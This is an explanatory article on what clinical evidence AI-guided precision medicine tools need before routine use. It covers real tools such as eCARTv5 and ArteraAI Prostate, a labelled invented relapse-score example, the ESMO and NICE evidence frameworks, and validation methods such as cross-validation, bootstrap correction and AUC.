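# Clinical Evidence for AI-Guided Precision Medicine Before Routine Use

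## What AI-guided precision medicine is and what has to be proved about it

AI-guided precision medicine means using the output of a machine-learning model to choose care for an individual patient. Precision medicine in the older sense tailors treatment to the particular patient instead of to the average person with the disease, as when a doctor adjusts a dose for body weight or picks a cancer drug after a genetic test of the tumour. A machine-learning model does part of that tailoring. Developers give a training procedure the records and outcomes of thousands of earlier patients, and the procedure finds the combinations of facts that tended to go with each outcome. The finished model takes in a new patient's record and produces a prediction, which a clinician can use to order a test, start or withhold a drug, or set a dose.

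By January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, according to Handler's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026). A hospital, clinic or health system (a "provider") must still decide whether to put a cleared tool into routine use, meaning ordinary care outside a study, where the output can change what happens to a patient. That decision depends on several kinds of evidence, and a tool can do very well on one kind and fail on another.

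### Scores, images and doses

Some tools compute a score from the health record. eCARTv5, a program for hospital wards, uses 97 items, including vital signs, laboratory results, age and nurses' notes, to estimate the chance that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. Staff can then check on high-risk patients sooner. Churpek, Carey and colleagues trained it on 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals and tested it at 21 hospitals in four other states (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 2025). The most influential inputs were the highest breathing rate of the past day, the amount of oxygen supplied, the lowest blood pressure and the heart rate, all of which ward nurses routinely watch.

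Other tools work from images. ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorised on 31 July 2025 (FDA, 2025), uses a biopsy to estimate a man's ten-year risk that his prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of the body, and his risk of dying from it. A pathologist picks the slide with the most abnormal-looking cancer, a scanner digitises it at high magnification, and the software assigns the man to a low, intermediate or high risk category. According to the FDA's summary, the developers trained the software on biopsy slides from randomised trials and other clinical studies whose follow-up recorded 1,133 cases of distant spread and 931 deaths from prostate cancer. Oncologists call such a measurement a biomarker, meaning a defined characteristic that indicates a disease process or a response to treatment.

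Dosing algorithms recommend the treatment itself. One system for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes proposes insulin doses for the next 24 hours, which a physician confirms or changes on the morning round. Chen, Chen and colleagues developed it from 38,406 insulin doses in the records of 3,275 patients (*Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, 2023). On data not used to fit it, its doses differed from the recorded ones by 6.9% on average. That figure measures agreement with the doses doctors prescribed, which may not have been the best.

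The same group then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), that assigned 149 inpatients either to the algorithm or to senior diabetes specialists for five days. Patients on the algorithm spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% for the specialists' patients. The trial aimed to rule out the algorithm being more than six percentage points worse, and it did.

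*Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?* (Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of dosing algorithms for drugs where a small dosing error can make treatment fail or poison the patient, chiefly the blood thinner warfarin and the transplant drug tacrolimus. Twelve of the studies looked only at past records, and few examined what happened to patients.

### How past patients become a probability

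The training of eCARTv5 illustrates the usual steps. Churpek and colleagues divided every hospital stay into eight-hour blocks. For each block, they gave the fitting procedure the data in the patient's record at the start and a label showing whether the patient deteriorated in the next eight hours. The procedure then built a long series of small decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, with every new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The finished model runs a new patient's data through all the trees and outputs a number.

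That number is a probability because a patient's record doesn't fully determine the outcome. Two patients with identical records can fare differently, since much of what affects their course, such as how the infection spreads or whether a nurse happens to pass the bed, isn't in the data. A model can at most estimate how often the event followed in past patients with similar records. Nobody can call a 30% risk right or wrong for a single patient, so it has to be checked in a group. Of 100 patients given a 30% risk, about 30 should have the event.

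The frequency a model predicts depends on the records used to train it, and developers sometimes alter those records on purpose. Deterioration is rare, and tree-based methods can perform poorly when almost every example ends well, so Churpek and colleagues discarded uneventful blocks until half of the remaining ones ended in an event. The model's raw probabilities therefore reflected a much higher event rate than a real ward has, and the developers transformed them into a score from 0 to 100. This score is not a percentage risk: when they tested the tool on past admissions at the 21 other hospitals, only 9.0% of readings at 93 or above were followed within a day by a death or an intensive-care transfer.

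The same dependence can appear between groups of patients who receive the same label. In the FDA's data on ArteraAI Prostate, 2.9% of the non-African American men whom the software rated low-risk had distant spread within ten years. The figure was 9.0% among African American men with the same rating, but that estimate is rough because the study included only 72 African American men.

Past records also reflect past treatment. If a hospital's doctors always treated a certain kind of patient aggressively, and those patients did well, the model will rate the next such patient as low-risk. A doctor who treats that patient less aggressively because of the rating removes the reason the risk was low. In this way, a model can predict well and still do harm once people act on it, a possibility van Amsterdam (2025) described in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

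### Predicting the course and choosing the treatment

A prognostic model predicts how a patient will fare, regardless of the treatment being considered. A treatment-selection model predicts which patients will gain more from one treatment than from another, and oncologists call its output a predictive biomarker. A high-risk patient can gain nothing from a drug that considerably helps a patient at modest risk.

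For men with intermediate-risk prostate cancer, one commercial version of the Artera test reports both the ten-year risk of spread and whether short-term hormone therapy is likely to add anything to radiotherapy. Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, used it on 200 Australian patients. The median risk of spread was 2.6% in men whom standard guidelines class as "unfavourable" and 1.7% in "favourable" men, but the test predicted a benefit from hormone therapy in almost the same share of each group, 15% and 14%. The FDA's authorisation of ArteraAI Prostate covers only prognosis.

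Treatment-selection models are the rarer kind, at least in heart disease. In *Unsupervised machine learning for cardiovascular disease*, Bresso, Lacomblez and colleagues (2025) write that few tools in the field predict treatment response. They regard patient subgroups that an algorithm finds in old data as hypotheses until a randomised trial tests them.

### An invented example: the relapse score

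Nobody has built the relapse score. The hospital, the patients and the counts are made up, so that the arithmetic stays simple. Hospital A uses its own records to train a model that predicts whether a patient will relapse within one year. It plans to give an add-on drug to every patient whose predicted risk is 20% or more. Among 1,000 of its patients, 150 relapse, and the score sorts them like this:

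| | Relapse within a year | No relapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 20% or more) | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| All patients | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

30% of the flagged patients relapse, compared with just under 9% of the others, so the score is prognostic. Hospital A wants to use it to decide which patients get a drug, but the table has no data on whether the drug works.

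### Analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility

The standard vocabulary for describing this gap comes from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary that the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group maintains.

Analytical validity means that a tool reliably measures or computes what it is supposed to. For the relapse score, the same record has to yield the same number each time, and laboratory values have to reach the model in the right units and from the right patient. For ArteraAI Prostate, three US laboratories scanned slides from 52 patient samples on five separate days to see whether the results agreed. Under the glossary's definition, analytical validation establishes a tool's technical performance but not its usefulness.

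Clinical validity means that the output matches the patient's actual condition or later outcome. The relapse score is clinically valid at Hospital A, where flagged patients relapse more than three times as often as unflagged ones. ArteraAI Prostate is also clinically valid. In the study of 886 patients that supported its authorisation, the ten-year risk of distant spread was 28.1% in the high-risk category and 3.3% in the low-risk category.

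In the strict sense, a tool has clinical utility if patients do better when their care follows its output than when it does not. Under the glossary's looser definition, a product can also qualify by providing "useful information" about a disease. The strict sense is the one that matters for a tool used to decide who gets a drug, because the patient bears the consequences of the decision.

Suppose the add-on drug does nothing for this disease. Hospital A computes the score without error and gives the drug to all 300 flagged patients. The same 90 relapse, the other 210 stay well as they would have anyway, and all 300 have put up with the side effects. Using the score left patients worse off, even though it had both analytical and clinical validity.

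This can happen even when the drug works. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, points out that an output may be reproducible and confirmed on outside patients, yet add little to what clinicians already know or lead to needless tests, anxiety and cost. If Hospital A's doctors were already giving the drug to mostly the same 300 people, the score would change almost nothing.

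Evidence often stops short of proving clinical utility. A test must change decisions to have clinical utility, but changing them falls well short of proving it. In the Australian trial, the Artera test changed 27.5% of decisions about hormone therapy, and 52 of the 74 men who had planned to have the therapy decided against it. That may have spared them months of side effects with no loss of benefit, or it may have left some of them without protection they needed. The trial had no comparison group, its authors included employees of the test's maker, and the long-term cancer results are not yet available.

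The insulin trial came closer to demonstrating clinical utility, but Ying and colleagues overstated the result a little in concluding that it did. Time in the glucose range is a biomarker, not a clinical outcome, which the FDA-NIH glossary defines as how a person feels, functions or survives. For five days, on specialist wards in three Chinese hospitals, the algorithm controlled blood sugar about as well as senior specialists did. The gain would probably be larger on wards without such specialists, but the trial did not include any.

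### The order of the tests

Someone who wants to put the relapse score into routine use has six steps to complete. Their order is based more on good sense than on rules. The early steps need little besides existing records, while the last changes the care of real patients, so it is better to find faults early. Regulators do not require all six steps. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a narrative review, reports that barely 3% of 146 FDA-authorised AI devices usable in cancer care cited validation in a trial.

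1. State the claim. Which patients is the score for, what decision will it change, and what care is it competing with?
2. Check the model on its own data. Among Hospital A patients whom the developers kept out of the training, do relapses come as often as the score predicts, and in the patients it flags?
3. Test whether it picks the right treatment. Do flagged patients gain more from the add-on drug than the other 700 would?
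4. Test it at other providers. Does the unchanged score still work on patients whom Hospital A never saw, and if not, why not?
5. Test it where it will be used. Does it work on this provider's patients, with this provider's live data, and does it need adjusting first?
6. Show that patients do better. When some patients' care follows the score and other patients' care does not, who fares better?

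## Stating the claim and matching the evidence to it

A testable claim needs six parts: the patients, the input data, the output, the decision that changes, the current care used for comparison, and the outcome that should improve. If a hospital says only that its relapse score "helps doctors target treatment", no study could disprove the claim, because the hospital hasn't specified who the patients are, what their doctors will do differently, or what counts as help.

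### Writing the claim for the relapse score

Hospital A intends the score for adults in remission who are about to start standard maintenance treatment. This restriction matters because the predicted risk loses its meaning for someone unlike the patients in the training records, such as a patient already in relapse.

The score uses each patient's age, number of earlier relapses, current drugs and latest blood results, as they stand in the record on the day maintenance treatment starts. If the model relied on a blood test that doctors order a month into treatment, it might predict relapse very well, but they couldn't use it for a choice they make on the first day.

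The score gives a patient's probability of relapse within one year and flags patients at 20% or more. Hospital A has to fix that cut-off before it tests the claim, because a team that chooses it afterwards can pick whichever value makes the results look best.

Doctors will offer the add-on drug to flagged patients and not to the others. Hospital A should also decide whether doctors may overrule the score, because a score they often overrule can have quite different effects from one they always follow.

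Developers most easily leave out the comparison, which can change the answer completely. Suppose Hospital A's records of 1,000 patients date from before the add-on drug was available, so the 150 relapses all occurred without it. Suppose also that the drug prevents a third of relapses in patients who take it, and that if doctors chose 300 patients by their own judgement, 75 of them would relapse without the drug. The score's 300 include 90 such patients.

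| Who gets the drug | Patients on the drug | Relapses within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 150 |
| 300 patients whom doctors choose unaided | 300 | 125 |
| 300 patients whom the score flags | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 |

Compared with no drug, care guided by the score prevents 30 relapses. Compared with doctors' own choices, it prevents five, because the doctors would have prevented the other 25 without the software. Compared with giving the drug to everyone, it leads to 20 more relapses but spares 700 people the drug, and whether that is a good trade depends on the side effects. A vendor would naturally quote the 30, but a hospital deciding whether to replace its present practice should use the comparison with its doctors' own choices.

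The last part is the outcome, which should matter to patients. For Hospital A, the outcomes are relapse within a year and serious side effects of the drug. A change in how many prescriptions doctors write would not be a suitable outcome.

The whole claim then reads:

> In adults in remission who are starting standard maintenance treatment at Hospital A, the relapse score estimates the probability of relapse within one year from the age, earlier relapses, current drugs and latest blood results in the patient's record on the day treatment starts. Doctors offer the add-on drug only to patients with a score of 20% or more, but may overrule the score if they record a reason. Compared with present practice, in which doctors choose without the score, fewer patients relapse within a year and serious side effects are no more common.

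Hospital A would need less evidence for a smaller claim. To show only that the score predicts relapse in these patients, it needs records and a year of follow-up. To show that flagged patients gain more from the drug than the others, it must also compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. The full claim requires comparing two ways of running the clinic.

### What a cancer panel requires for each kind of claim

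The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), a professional body for cancer doctors, has published a scale of this kind for AI-based biomarkers. In *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, published online in November 2025, Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues describe how 37 experts agreed on it. The panel included oncologists, pathologists, radiologists, statisticians, computer scientists, ethicists, regulatory specialists and a patient advocate.

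The panel used a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote anonymously over several rounds and the organisers revise the questions in between. The first round collected possible criteria. In the second and third, the panel voted on specific statements, and a fourth round followed peer review. A statement reached consensus if at least 75% of the panel agreed. Support between 50% and 75% counted as majority approval, which carries less weight.

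The requirements reflect expert judgement. Nobody has tested whether tools that meet them do more good than tools that don't, and several panel members reported fees or advisory roles with drug companies or makers of pathology software. Still, the panel explained in some detail how stronger claims should require stronger evidence.

| Class | What the tool does | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads a known marker from the same data a human expert would use | Agreement with at least two experts who see neither the tool's results nor each other's |
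| B | Estimates a known marker from different data, often cheaper or easier to get | Comparison with the standard test in past patients |
| C1 | Predicts the patient's course from patterns the model found itself | Good-quality past data from trials or ordinary care, and comparison with prognostic markers already in use |
| C2 | Predicts who benefits from a treatment | Comparison of at least two treatment groups, and a prospective clinical trial if the treatment is new |

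A prospective study enrols patients and then follows them. A retrospective study uses data that someone has already collected, which is cheaper and quicker but limits the researchers to the patients and measurements the original collectors chose.

Class A tools need the least evidence. One example is software that measures PD-L1, a protein on tumour cells that pathologists normally estimate by eye to help doctors decide on immunotherapy. To replace the pathologist, the software's error must be no larger than the disagreement among trained readers. Earlier drug trials have linked the marker to treatment, so the software only has to measure it correctly across different scanners and laboratory methods.

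A class B tool infers the marker from other data. EAGLE, for instance, estimates from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR, which doctors otherwise find by genetic testing. A false negative is the dangerous error because the patient could miss a drug that targets the mutation, so the panel wants the standard test to confirm every negative result unless the tool has proved at least as good as that test.

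EAGLE's developers avoided most of this risk because every patient still had full genetic sequencing. The software only reduced the number of extra rapid tests, which use up scarce tumour tissue. The developers also ran a silent trial, in which the model ran on live patient data but clinicians did not see its output. Most of the panel thought class B tools should go through a silent trial, but support fell short of consensus, so Aldea and colleagues recommend these trials without requiring them.

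The panel also split over class B tools good enough to replace the molecular test, meaning that their error rate is comparable to or better than the variation between standard laboratory tests. Even with such a tool, 28.6% of the experts would want a confirmatory test before treatment. The panel did agree to require, for the next year or two, a retrospective check against patients' clinical results as well as against the laboratory test. Aldea and colleagues explain this by the discomfort many oncologists feel about treating based on an image alone. That discomfort is a reason to go slowly, but it isn't evidence that an accurate class B tool would mislead anyone.

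A tool can also be accurate but give too little detail to guide treatment, and more validation won't fix that. Some drugs work only on one variant of a mutated gene, such as the G12C variant of KRAS. A tool that detects KRAS mutations but can't identify the variant can be used only to select patients for further testing.

### New markers, and where the relapse score falls

Developers train Class C tools directly on patient outcomes, not to reproduce an established marker. For prognostic tools (C1), retrospective data meet the minimum standard. The panel also wants these tools compared with several validated prognostic markers from routine care, so that a new score isn't accepted if it only captures what doctors already measure.

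Evidence for a C2 claim, which concerns treatment selection, must include at least two groups, such as treated and untreated patients, within each category of the marker. Without an untreated group, a good result among marker-positive patients might only mean that they would have done well anyway. Aldea and colleagues cite as an example the predictive version of the Artera prostate test, which researchers validated with data from a randomised trial of short-term hormone therapy. The therapy significantly reduced distant spread only in men whom the test marked as likely to benefit.

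The panel reached consensus that a C2 marker needs prospective validation within a clinical trial when it guides the use of a new treatment. It did not reach consensus on standard treatments, though a majority thought that markers of response might need prospective validation and that retrospective data could be enough for markers of resistance. The argument for accepting retrospective data is that doctors already know the effects of standard treatments well, so a carefully planned analysis of old records, adjusted for differences between the groups, can test the marker. Whether a tool needs a trial will often depend on how far such adjustment can be trusted when estimating treatment benefit.

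The relapse score falls into class C1 if Hospital A uses it to tell patients what to expect, but into C2 if the hospital uses it to choose who gets the add-on drug. If the drug is new, the C2 use needs at least a prospective trial. Even strong C1 evidence therefore can't justify Hospital A's plan. EBAI covers cancer, but Aldea and colleagues consider its core principles relevant to other diseases. Classes can also change in the other direction. A measurement of the protein TROP2 in lung cancer began as a C2 marker because researchers discovered that it predicted response to a particular drug. Once others have validated it, a new program that estimates the same measurement would belong in class A or B.

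For every class, the panel requires several measures of performance, a check that predicted risks match observed ones, and validation on patients entirely independent of the training data. It also requires evidence for each cancer type and each kind of sample, and automated monitoring after adoption. It recommends checks for bias between patient groups but does not require them. Explanations of the model's reasoning are also optional, though the panel suggests tests that could expose a model relying on irrelevant features. In one of these, researchers blank out the relevant tissue in an image and check that performance drops.

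Aldea and colleagues write that a biomarker ready for clinical use must have demonstrated clinical utility as well as regulatory clearance. Yet C1 requires only a retrospective study, which can't show that patients do better when doctors use the marker. Even a C2 study shows that the marker identifies the right patients for a drug, which falls somewhat short of showing that a clinic gets better results with it than without it.

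### NICE's framework for health software in general

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) covers a much wider range of products, from symptom diaries to diagnostic software. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the UK's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. It wrote the framework for buyers, who don't have to use it. NICE last updated the text in August 2022 and was still directing companies to it on its *Digital health* page in May 2026.

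Four of NICE's 21 standards closely match the parts of the claim. A company should describe the product's intended purpose and target population, the current path of care, the path with the product, and the expected difference in health, costs and resources. Hospital A's claim covers most of this but not costs. NICE also asks for an analysis of the effect on the buyer's budget, and a cost-effectiveness analysis if the product would cost the buyer a lot.

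NICE sorts products by the risk they pose, and puts most regulated medical software in tier C, the highest. Within that tier it distinguishes software that informs later care, software that drives care by guiding the next test or treatment, software that diagnoses, and software that treats. Tools that predict how a disease will progress or how a patient will respond to treatment belong to the group that drives care. For this group, NICE asks for at least one high-quality study in a setting relevant to the UK. The study may be a trial, a test of accuracy, or a comparison with existing tests.

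The relapse score could therefore satisfy NICE with much weaker evidence than the ESMO panel would accept. A single good study of its accuracy might be enough, even though the hospital wants to use the score to decide who gets a drug. NICE cautions that accuracy alone doesn't show clinical utility for tools that lead to a diagnosis, and suggests linking accuracy to studies of what happens to patients afterwards. It prefers randomised trials only for software that treats a condition. This distinction seems wrong, because the wrong treatment is as bad for a patient when software recommends it as when software delivers it.

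In other respects, NICE asks for more than the panel. It wants evidence of a successful pilot in the UK system, showing that users accept the product and that it causes no unintended harm. For AI products, the pilot may include running the software silently on local data. NICE also expects the company and the buyer to agree on how they will track changes in performance, including any decline in particular patient groups.

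### No agreed level of proof

The two frameworks disagree on the kind of tool that precision medicine depends on, so it is understandable that the editors of *Nature Medicine* wrote in an April 2026 editorial that "there is no clear agreement on what level of evidence should be required" before readers believe claims of clinical impact. According to Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*, they also wrote that evidence of value to patients, providers or health systems remains scarce, and that the result is often premature adoption.

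The editors' main proposal is to match the evidence to the strength of the claim. According to Brady, in *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI*, they hold that a company claiming its tool improves workflow should have to run an implementation study to show that staff can fit the tool into their work without delay, extra burden or unintended harm. They also want guidelines to cover clinical impact as well as statistical measures. The editorial calls for a framework but doesn't supply one or specify how much evidence a given claim needs.

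Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had links to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or return to hospital. Many of the others may not need such a study. For example, the claim that a program measures an organ on a scan as well as a radiologist does is a class A claim. But probably more than three of the 1,357 devices can change how a patient fares.

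### Whether AI should meet the standard for drugs

Before a new drug enters routine use, its maker normally has to show in controlled trials that people who take it do better than people who don't. *AI in Drug Development*, from DIA Global Forum, a magazine for drug developers, argues that AI claimed to offer clinical benefit must meet the same standards as the treatments it aims to improve or replace, including randomised trials. It also argues that the more a product is claimed to transform care, the more extensive its trials should be. Its reasons are to protect patients, spend health budgets sensibly and build trust.

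Treatment selection adds a further reason, because a program that selects patients for a drug also excludes others from it. If it selects badly, patients suffer as they would from a bad drug, and the error may be harder to see because each patient still receives a treatment that some doctor might reasonably have chosen.

The most common objection to trials is that they are too slow. A trial may take years, and developers update models far more often than chemists change a molecule. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, concedes that by the time a journal publishes a study of a language model, the model is out of date, which lets enthusiasts blame any poor result on old technology. Topol answers that they should then prove the newer model is better and publish quickly. For tools that help doctors make critical diagnoses or treatment decisions, Topol wants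 prospective studies, ideally randomised, with independent judges of the health outcomes. For updates, the ESMO panel sets a less demanding minimum, which is to compare each new version with the old one on past data. That seems a workable compromise for small changes, but it would be a poor way to approve a model that recommends the drug to a substantially different set of patients.

Others object that software varies too much for one standard. Even reports of the *Nature Medicine* editorial differ on this. According to Brady, one of its points is that AI validation should meet the same standard as drug development. Developments Today's *Medical AI is spreading faster than the evidence behind it* presents drugs as a reference point and adds that software need not face exactly the same regulation, as long as the evidence is in proportion to the claim. Class A shows why proportion matters.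 If a program reads PD-L1 as well as pathologists do, a new trial of immunotherapy would mostly repeat earlier findings and keep a useful program out of clinics in the meantime.

Topol's examples complicate the case for trials, because good trial evidence hasn't been enough to get tools adopted. In 44 randomised trials, AI assistance consistently helped doctors find more polyps during colonoscopy, yet it has not become part of standard practice. Doctors and patients have taken up chatbots in very large numbers, with little evidence that they improve health. A strict trial requirement could therefore hold back tools whose makers comply without limiting those that spread without approval. However, this supports better rules on payment and adoption more than it supports trusting an untested tool.

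The evidence standard for drugs is too weak for AI models in one respect. A model's output depends on local scanners, laboratory methods and record-keeping, whereas a tablet has the same contents in every hospital. A successful trial at one provider therefore does not show that the model will work at another, which is why NICE suggests running it silently on local data and the ESMO panel wants monitoring after adoption.

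Most of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. Few people would demand a drug-style trial for a program that counts stained cells, and the case for a trial is strong when a program decides who gets a new drug. The remaining dispute is over programs that guide the choice between standard treatments, where the ESMO panel could not reach 75% agreement. Hospital A's case is less open to dispute because it claims that fewer patients will relapse, and the only direct way to test that is to count relapses with and without the score.

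## Measuring accuracy on the data the model was built from

Before Hospital A counts relapses with and without its score, it should check that the predicted risks are right for its own patients. This is the easiest part of the claim to test because the records already exist. It is also where a team can most easily overestimate its model's accuracy, because developers tend to judge a model, directly or indirectly, on the same patients they used to build it.

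### Overfitting and too few events

Fitting a model means adjusting it until its predictions match the outcomes in the training records as closely as possible. Some of the patterns it picks up will hold for future patients, and others are accidents of those records. For example, if the only four patients with a potassium level of exactly 4.7 all happened to relapse, a flexible enough model will give a high risk to the next patient with that level. Fitting such accidents is called overfitting, and an overfitted model predicts outcomes very well for its training patients but less well for everybody else.

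Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured how much testing a model on the data it was built from can overstate its accuracy. They used data on 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 trial, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, built a model on each sample and tested it on that same sample. The models used four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten that were random noise. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for a model that ranks patients no better than chance and 1 for a model that ranks them perfectly. A model built on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. In small samples the AUC ranged from 0.7 to almost 1 and was much too high on average. In very large samples the excess was negligible.

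The number of patients with the rarer outcome limits a model more than the total number of patients does. A model built from 10,000 patients, 20 of whom relapsed, has only 20 examples of a relapse. *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (2026) used records of 108 intensive-care patients, of whom 71 had the outcome and 37 did not, to fit a model with 16 candidate predictors. That left about two patients without the outcome for each predictor. The researchers calculated that they needed about 935 patients, so they presented their results as exploratory. Hospital A, with 150 relapses among 1,000 patients, could easily have a similar problem. If its drug list and blood panel came to 40 predictors, it would have fewer than four relapses for each.

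Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, simulated how training on too few patients affects a model that predicts complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. They generated outcomes for a large population from a formula with nine predictors, which they treated as the truth. The formula had an AUC of 0.76, so no model could do much better. They drew 1,000 training samples of each size, built a model on each sample and tested it on 100,000 other women. Ordinary regression trained on 75 women had an average AUC of 0.68, but the result ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 depending on which women were in the sample. With 456 women, the minimum given by a standard sample size formula for regression models, the average was 0.75.

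Two machine-learning methods did worse. Gradient boosting, the kind of tree-building that produced eCARTv5, averaged 0.64 with 75 women and 0.67 with 456. A random forest, which averages many separate trees, reached 0.66 and 0.69 with deep trees. The test somewhat favored regression, because Riley and colleagues generated the outcomes from a regression formula and let the boosted trees grow to 15 levels, far deeper than usual. Still, the results show that a sample large enough for regression may be much too small for a more flexible method.

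*Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (2026) argues the opposite. In all of its examples, the regression formula gave a larger sample size than necessary. For one Canadian health survey, 100 people were enough, while the formula gave 3,667 and the article's own method gave 855. The disagreement may be partly about the goal, since a sample large enough to rank patients well can still be too small to estimate their risks accurately. Teams can avoid the dispute by simulating the modelling method they plan to use, as Riley and colleagues did.

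Few teams calculate how many patients they need. In radiomics, where models make predictions from numerical features that software extracts from scans, *Overlooked and underpowered* (2025) found that fewer than a tenth of studies justified their sample size. More than half of the models had too few patients even by the weaker of two standards, and the median shortfall was 100 patients. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (2025) describes the same problem in cancer research.

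### Data leakage and the best of many models

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for judging studies of prediction models, defines data leakage strictly, as developers accidentally letting data used to build a model into its evaluation. Many people also use the term more broadly, for cases where a predictor contains information about the outcome that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. Either kind of leakage can give a useless model an excellent AUC.

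Suppose Hospital A's record system replaces each patient's old drug list with the current one. The developers extract the data two years after treatment began, when the patients who relapsed have a rescue drug on their lists. The model gives anyone on the rescue drug a very high risk, and its AUC is close to 1. But doctors would use the score on the day maintenance treatment starts, when no patient is on the rescue drug. Testing on held-back patients won't reveal the mistake, because their drug lists contain it too. The developers have to check the date of every predictor against the date of the prediction.

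The same patient can also end up in both the training data and the test data. Some of Hospital A's patients have been in remission more than once, and each remission has its own row. If the developers split the rows at random, one of a patient's rows may go into training and another into the test. A flexible model can then match the two rows through an unusual combination of age, drugs and blood results, and predict the outcome in the training row. Splitting by patient instead of by row prevents this. This precaution matters even more for ward tools such as eCARTv5, whose developers cut each hospital stay into eight-hour blocks, so one patient can supply dozens of rows.

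A subtler leak occurs when a team uses all its data to choose the predictors and only then sets some patients aside for testing, because those patients have already influenced the model. For this reason, the guide *Developing clinical prediction models* (2024) says that internal validation must repeat every modelling step, including variable selection.

Choosing the best of many models on the test set also overstates accuracy. Suppose a team builds 20 models that all have a true AUC of 0.70 and tests them on the same 200 patients, 30 of whom relapse. In a test that small, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.06 in either direction. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would show an AUC of about 0.80 on average. The errors overlap because all 20 models are tested on the same patients, so the real excess is smaller, but the team will still report an AUC above the winning model's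 true 0.70. Collins and colleagues warn of a version of this in which researchers split the data repeatedly until the test result looks good. A team can avoid this problem by choosing the model on one set of patients and measuring its accuracy on another.

### Cross-validation and bootstrap correction

The simplest internal validation is to set aside some patients, often 30%, and test the model on them once. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) reviewed 119 studies and found that 54 had split their data, 39 of them at random. Another 11 had tested their models on the development data. Collins and colleagues advise against random splits in most cases. Splitting a small dataset leaves too few patients to build the model or to test it, and a very large dataset produces so little overfitting that a split adds almost nothing. They make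 an exception for models that take too long to build repeatedly, such as large neural networks, as long as both parts are very large.

Cross-validation uses every patient for both purposes. At Hospital A it would go like this:

1. Divide the 1,000 patients at random into ten groups of 100.
2. Build a model from scratch on nine of the groups, repeating every step, including the choice of predictors and settings.
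3. Use it to predict relapse in the group left out, and compare the predictions with what happened.
4. Do the same for each of the other groups, then average the ten results.

The ten temporary models serve only to measure performance, and the score that doctors use is built from the data of all 1,000 patients. Each patient has a prediction from a temporary model built without that patient's data. Hospital A's table of 300 flagged and 700 unflagged patients should come from these predictions.

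Bootstrap correction instead estimates how much the model flatters itself and subtracts that amount. The AUCs here are made up:

1. Build the model on all 1,000 patients and measure its AUC on the same patients, say 0.80.
2. Draw 1,000 patients at random from the 1,000, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients will appear two or three times, and a little over a third won't appear at all.
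3. Build a new model on this sample, again repeating every step, and measure its AUC on the sample, say 0.81.
4. Measure the new model on the original 1,000 patients, say 0.75. The difference, 0.06, is the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times and average the differences.
6. Subtract the average from the AUC in step 1. If the average is 0.06, the corrected AUC is 0.74.

The bootstrap method works because a bootstrap sample relates to the original patients roughly as the original patients relate to the population they came from. In the CRASH-2 data, bootstrap estimates were closer to the models' performance in the full population than split-sample estimates were.

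Both methods measure accuracy only in the source population. Every bootstrap sample and every left-out group contains Hospital A's patients, whose data reflect the same laboratory, record-keeping habits and treatment choices. If Hospital A's blood tests read 10% higher than other hospitals', the test patients' results are also 10% higher, so the validation can't reveal the problem. A model can therefore do well on internal validation and fail elsewhere, as happened with models built on schizophrenia trials.

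Developers with data from many sites can get some warning of problems at new sites by leaving out one site at a time instead of a random group. Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, used this method to predict heart failure from the records of 871,687 people at 225 English general practices. A model with eight predictors ranked patients about equally well everywhere, with an average AUC of 0.81 and an expected range of 0.76 to 0.85 at a new practice. But its predicted risks could be far too high or too low at a particular practice. On average, 95 people developed heart failure for every 100 the model predicted, but at a new practice the figure could plausibly be anything from 64 to 141.

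The results can also be reassuring. The ISARIC 4C model, which predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will get worse, was developed with data from 74,944 patients in nine UK regions. Its AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 when one region was left out at a time. Hospital A has data only from its own patients, so it can't run this check.

### What the AUC means

The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who relapsed than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Hospital A has 150 patients who relapsed and 850 who didn't, which makes 150 × 850 = 127,500 pairs with one patient from each group. An AUC of 0.74 means that the model gave the higher risk to the patient who relapsed in 94,350 of those pairs.

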